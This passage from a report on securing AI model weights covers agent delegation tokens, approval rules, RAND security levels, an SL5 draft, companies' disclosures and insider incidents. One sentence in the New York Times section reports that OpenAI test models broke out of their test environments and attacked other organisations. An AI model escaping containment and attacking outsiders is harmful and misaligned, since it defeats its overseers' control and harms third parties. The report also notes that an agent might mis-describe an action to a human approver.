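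SPIFFE depends on control of the infrastructure where the program runs, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. That suits an AI company's own cluster better than agents that work across several companies. South adds that confirming what a program is may not be enough for an agent, because its behaviour matters too, and recommends recording details such as the agent's underlying model and version.

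An agent working for an engineer also has to show whose authority it is using. South recommends delegation instead of impersonation, so the token names both the person and the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed building this on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app use part of someone's account without their password. A token for one testing job might contain the following.

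| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The engineer's account | Shows whose authority the agent is using |
| Agent | Test agent 417 | Shows which program acted |
| Scope | Send test questions to checkpoint 12 | Prevents copying or changing the weights |
| Audience | The evaluation server | Makes the token useless elsewhere |
| Expiry | Ten minutes | Limits the damage if someone steals it |
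| Public key | The agent's own | Requires proof that the sender holds the matching private key |

The last field works much like the binding of a session token to a laptop. The server should allow only what the person, the agent and the task all permit:

allowed = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

An engineer who can read 40 checkpoints can use an agent that can query only one. If that agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second should get no more access than the first had. South warns that current systems lack clear ways to narrow permissions as agents delegate to one another. NIST says a specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to address this.

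Narrow scopes are difficult to write when nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. Booth and colleagues left this as an open question. Broad scopes give the agent more access than it needs, but very narrow ones make it request more access repeatedly. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce these requests. The engineer reviews the agent's planned actions once, and the agent asks again only if it needs to do something outside the plan.

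Shared agents are harder still, because one that answers questions in a team's chat channel may reveal restricted results to a colleague who couldn't have opened them. South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions. Until one exists, the company could limit such an agent to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

South also warns that agents that operate a browser or desktop bypass the controls on software interfaces. An agent that clicks through the engineer's logged-in browser looks like the engineer to the server. The company could require these agents to run on separate machines under their own accounts.

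South considers existing standards adequate for an agent that works inside one company while its user is present, but less so for agents that work unattended or across organisations. In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect of agent identity and what developers have implemented. NIST also accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten of its principles, according to Biometric Update.

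### Requiring a person before software touches the weights

An agent, like a researcher, can run most tests through a restricted interface, so its token should never include permission to export or replace a checkpoint. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes giving an agent permissions directly from letting it act through an intermediary. An intermediary is safer for weights because a small transfer service can hold those permissions and carry out only approved requests.

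If a job does require an export, the agent can prepare the request, but the engineer and a second person should each authenticate again to approve it. South describes a suitable standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent asks the login server for approval, the server contacts the person on a separate device, and the agent can do other work while it waits. The request can include a message explaining the action. If the agent writes that message, it may describe the action wrongly, so the approver's device should build its description from the request that the storage system will carry out.

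Some software has to access weights when nobody is present to authenticate. For example, a training job saves checkpoints overnight, and an inference server reloads the model after a crash. The company can give each program its own identity with a single narrow permission. The training job may write new checkpoints but read only the latest one, and only if it has to restart. The inference server may read one model but not send files outside its cluster.

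Two people should approve and sign any change to programs that can access model weights, because an insider who can change a training job's code can use the job's permission without requesting access to a checkpoint.

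## What security standards require and what AI companies disclose

Published lists of controls draw on most of the methods described so far. Companies can follow these lists, and outsiders can compare a company's practices with them. For model weights, the usual starting point is RAND's 2024 study, which describes a benchmark system for each of its five security levels. RAND says these benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a company that claims to meet Security Level 3 (SL3) is giving its own opinion unless it names an outside assessor.

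### RAND's five levels

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The table lists the main additions that concern people.

| Level | Login and approval | Physical entry | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two factors, usually a password and a texted or app code | Guards at the cloud provider's data centres | Basic security training |
| SL2 | A security key for sensitive actions | ID readers at secure areas, and a log of visitors | Regular training and phishing drills |
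| SL3 | No standing access; two approvers for changes to sensitive code | Two locked or staffed barriers on every route to the machines | Background checks, repeated screening, caps on the number of people with access |
| SL4 | Strong random passwords and keys; a delay for review | A log of all access, and no devices near the machines | A more advanced insider programme, with occasional integrity tests |
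| SL5 | No way to recover a lost key | Supervision of everyone, and routine device inspections | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information |

Security keys first appear at SL2, where they cover any direct access to the weights and any change to code or settings that affects security. RAND suggests asking for the key at every such action, or at any action attempted more than about 60 seconds after the last login. An engineer who makes one sensitive request every two minutes for six hours would touch her key 180 times a day, and each touch would give malware a chance to substitute its own request. The rule works better if the company keeps routine work out of the sensitive category.

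For SL2, RAND gives changing passwords every several months as an example of a strong policy. That example is now outdated, because NIST's 2025 guidelines forbid forced periodic changes. The conflict matters less once staff log in with security keys.

RAND leaves insider threats out of the threat model for SL2, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. They enter at SL3, where even authorised users lose the ability to read the weights directly. RAND offers three ways to let them keep working:

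- They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's output.
- They can run any code they like on a machine that restricts how much data comes out.
- They can work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Under the second option, RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. A model that takes up one terabyte at 16 bits per weight would still be useful at 4 bits per weight, so a thief would have to take just 250 gigabytes. One researcher would need almost 21 years to get that much out, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only five months. A person who can reset researchers' logins could gain that control, and is therefore a greater danger than any one researcher. RAND also advises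 assuming that the useful part of a model is no more than a tenth of its full size, which would shorten both times.

At SL3, RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy. Nobody may bypass the two-person rule for sensitive code, for example by opening the files directly instead of through the usual tool.

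Under RAND's proposals, staff with access to weights would go through extensive screening every six months. To deter theft, the company would also tell them that it monitors their use of the weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a reason to make it easy to report concerns, although the figure covers only people who were caught, and behaviour often looks more worrying in hindsight.

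At SL3, the red team, a group hired to attack the company's own systems, would receive real employee credentials. This tests what an insider could do after a valid login, a stage that an ordinary penetration test from outside may never reach.

RAND's detailed lists for the first three security levels include no fingerprint or iris reader. The ban on sharing accounts starts at SL1, but a company could follow every login measure and still be unable to show who had logged in.

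At SL4, RAND requires hardware, not software, to enforce the most important checks. These include the output limit, so an administrator who takes over the server can't raise it. At SL5, except in production use, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and someone who loses a key has no other way in. This removes a fallback that attackers like to exploit, but it also means an accident could make data permanently unreadable. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

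The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### The 2026 framework for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) covers in more detail the level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. It proposes 262 controls against 31 highly feasible routes of attack. The controls come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue that US federal agencies use. The catalogue has separate families of controls for identification and authentication, personnel security and physical protection.

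The catalogue's controls are easier to audit than the 2024 benchmarks, which describe measures in a sentence or two that companies can read differently. Each control has a number and a standard text, so an auditor can ask for evidence that a company has carried it out. Companies that sell to the US government will already have many of the controls in place.

RAND designed the framework for companies to introduce in stages over an estimated six to 12 months. The total of 262 controls is a poor measure of strength, because an annual review of a list and a ban on reading the weights each count as one control. A company that had implemented 250 of them might still lack the few that would stop an engineer from copying a checkpoint.

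### A draft for the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they decided to.

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network connection to that information. Every entrance and exit of a Red Zone has a booth with interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person. Thiergart and colleagues intend the booths to prevent both tailgating and credential sharing. The sensors address tailgating, but the authentication prevents sharing only if one of the factors is a biometric,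 and the draft does not specify whether one must be.

Only staff at SenL-5, the most closely vetted of the draft's five tiers, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one tier below and outside technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. If work in a zone continued around the clock, keeping two people there would take 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks. A company with several sites would therefore need dozens of people at the top tier, even though the aim is to have very few because each is a possible target for bribery or threats.

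The draft's dual-authorisation rule requires two people to approve an operation on weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Two researchers on the same project therefore can't approve each other's exports.

The draft also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, the innermost part of the network, where systems have direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to hold even if every other defence has failed. At an assumed speed of one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take 185 days to transfer. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. A thief who can't use the network would therefore want one of those drives and its key, and the rules about custodians and two-person presence matter most while somebody is preparing the drive.

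The draft's section on identification and authentication covers only AI chips, not staff logins. The chips must prove their identity with a secret built into the hardware, and must authenticate each other before exchanging data. The draft is a partial overlay, a set of additions to existing controls. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, which already cover users. The omission of staff logins therefore doesn't mean that passwords are good enough for people.

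The draft would repeat the screening of SenL-5 staff every 13 months, whereas RAND's older benchmark calls for it every six months at SL3, a lower level. The draft's screening goes deeper, with interviews of the employee and references, so it isn't necessarily weaker. But an employee who ran into debt just after an interview could go more than a year before the next one.

### What the companies say

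Public information about staff access at five AI companies is a mix of promises, the companies' own accounts of their current practices, and press reports based on unnamed sources.

Anthropic gave the most specific description in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. It said it used more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The data limits resemble the physical limit in the SL5 draft, but Anthropic did not say what speed they allow or how much they depend on software.

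OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described an internal service that grants temporary access, and said that access to storage containing sensitive weights required approval from more than one person.

The best-known report of biometrics at an AI company is a July 2025 Financial Times article about OpenAI. Citing people familiar with the company's practices, the newspaper reported that staff could enter certain rooms at its offices only by scanning their fingerprints. It also reported that OpenAI kept much of its technology on offline systems and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. The article gave no error rates and no details of how the scanners handle fake fingerprints or what happens when a scan fails, so outsiders can't tell how hard the scanners are to get past.

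The scanners also protect only the rooms that have them. More than a year after that report, staff found a hidden recorder. Prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer had planted it in a conference room he had no permission to enter.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend security controls broadly aligned with SL2 for models with some dangerous capabilities, and with SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The framework leaves the choice of authentication method, such as security keys or biometrics, to whoever implements it. The strongest evidence of how Google employees log in is still the company's 2018 statement that all of them had to use security keys.

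Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits the company to limiting access to a core research team if it judges a model to be high-risk. If it judges the risk to be critical, it will limit access to a small number of experts and protect the model as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition gives Meta considerable discretion over how much protection to provide.

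xAI stated in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. The same month it sued Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential data in July. If xAI's allegation is right, one person outside any government had taken at least some sensitive material shortly before the company made its claim, although the suit doesn't establish that he took weights.

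| Company | Measure | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two people authorise access to weights; limits on outbound data | Company's description |
| OpenAI | Several people approve access to sensitive weights | Company's description |
| OpenAI | Fingerprint scanners at certain rooms | Press report |
| Google DeepMind | Security aligned with SL2 to SL4, depending on capability | Recommendation in its own framework |
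| Meta | Access for a core team or a few experts, depending on risk | Conditional commitment |
| xAI | Enough security to stop a motivated non-state actor | Company's description |

None of these statements came with published findings from an outside assessor on how staff log in or who can access the weights. Most are more than a year old, and security practices may have improved or weakened since. The number of controls is not very informative, since Anthropic's 100 and the 262 in the new SL3 framework may divide the same measures differently.

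The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains further promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. That chapter lists multi-factor authentication and background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, though signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goal. Meta declined to sign, but in 2023 it had joined other companies in promising the White House to limit access to weights to people whose jobs require it and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats.

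### Whether Anthropic's standard covers insiders

Despite their similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales and treat insiders differently. SL3 is meant to withstand insiders. In May 2025, about a week before announcing that the ASL-3 protections were in effect, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 has to stop.

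Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. By his reading, the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop weight theft by employees who had any access to systems that process the weights. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said how many employees had such access, and guessed that it could be most of the technical staff. Anthropic regarded the change as minor.

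Anthropic hasn't published how many people have such access, so it's unclear how much the exclusion matters. If ten administrators have it, the standard still covers almost everyone, but if several hundred engineers do, it leaves out most of the people who could carry out a theft. The two-party rule applies to exactly this excluded group, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the rule and its other measures would be enough to stop them.

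Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a related objection later in 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic's weights are also stored in data centres owned by large cloud companies. The ASL-3 standard still covered corporate espionage teams, and Habryka argued that Anthropic probably couldn't stop such a team if it worked for the company that controlled the machines. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, replied that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners.

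That reply answers the question of whether Anthropic applies the same rules everywhere, but it doesn't show whether those rules would stop a cloud provider's own technicians. An outsider would need to see an audit or the contracts to judge that. The technicians never go through Anthropic's hiring checks or log in with its keys. The relevant protection against them is encryption that keeps the weights secure while the chips are using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

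### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Former employees also provide information about what companies do, and their reasons for speaking differ from a press office's. In November 2026, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express cited five people familiar with OpenAI who said that staff had warned executives and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

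Their main complaint was about authorisation. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The five people also said much research documentation was on GitHub and the chat service Slack. Three people said OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

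According to a court filing reported by The Indian Express, the engineer charged over the recorder had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If so, a better login would not have stopped him, because the tool was meant for employees and gave them broad access.

OpenAI answered that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that the shared repository does not hold the model weights or all of its code, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that it now regularly reviews its internal tools. One source reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

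These accounts are compatible, because the weights could be well protected while information that helps someone reach or reproduce them remains widely available. Reuters' sources are unnamed and outsiders can't check most of what they said, but some of it has independent support. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026, with help from an Anthropic model, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks.

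An earlier New York Times story, carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, is based partly on emails the newspaper had seen. Two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to meet the release date, and the employees said no new protections followed. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. A spokesperson said OpenAI took all such concerns seriously and acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

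On 3 November OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint" in a post reproduced by Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, will test OpenAI's defences, and OpenAI has raised its rewards for reporting flaws to up to $172,000. A few days earlier, Cathedral had said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact information and basic user account records. Cathedral's testing is a real outside check on OpenAI, but the public will learn little from it unless OpenAI publishes the results.

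### What tighter access costs research

Competition may explain why a company would knowingly leave access broad despite warnings like those at OpenAI. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense, The Indian Express reported. On this view, a company that adds approvals and closed rooms will fall behind one that doesn't, and its models may no longer be worth stealing.

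Limiting what researchers can see may also hinder their work. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss unfinished ideas freely, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and encourage discoveries. A researcher allowed to see only her own project can't notice that a colleague has already solved her problem. OpenAI restricted knowledge of one model to a named group, and a person quoted by the Financial Times in 2025 complained that "you either had everything or nothing".

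Some security requirements would make technical work on models harder. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings requires full access to the weights, which SL3 would forbid outside an isolated room. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves, so a researcher would have to get every version of her code tested and signed before running it there. Thiergart and colleagues would allow faster experiments elsewhere on the protected network, away from the weights.

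RAND's experts disagreed most about these drawbacks. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over output limits. Some thought the limits would be a very useful defence and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt it. No experiment has tested which side is right.

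The working time lost to a control probably depends more on how often it interrupts people than on how strict it is. A company with 200 authorised staff, each working a 40-hour week, would lose 0.5% of their working time if they made 40 requests a week in total that needed a second approval and each request kept an engineer waiting for an hour. It would lose 6.25% if smaller interruptions instead took half an hour a day from everyone.

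Those losses amount to roughly two days of progress a year for the approvals and 23 for the constant interruptions. Suppose a theft would erase a six-month lead over the company's rivals. The approvals would then be worthwhile if they lowered the yearly chance of theft by more than one percentage point, and the interruptions if they lowered it by more than 12.5 points. This simple comparison assumes that an hour lost anywhere slows the company equally. Delaying the person who has to restart a failed training run by an hour does far more harm, so a company should make sure that approvers are available around the clock before it introduces the rule.

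The early steps are also much less burdensome than the later ones. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies a similar five-level scale to research ideas instead of weights, finds that the first two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel. DePue's argument is stronger against those measures than against security keys or a second approval for exports.

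If a company weighs only the time security measures take against the lead it could lose to a theft, it will do too little to protect its model, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. For example, criminals could use it to attack hospitals. RAND gives this harm to others as a reason for policymakers to help decide security levels, which companies have so far set largely by themselves.
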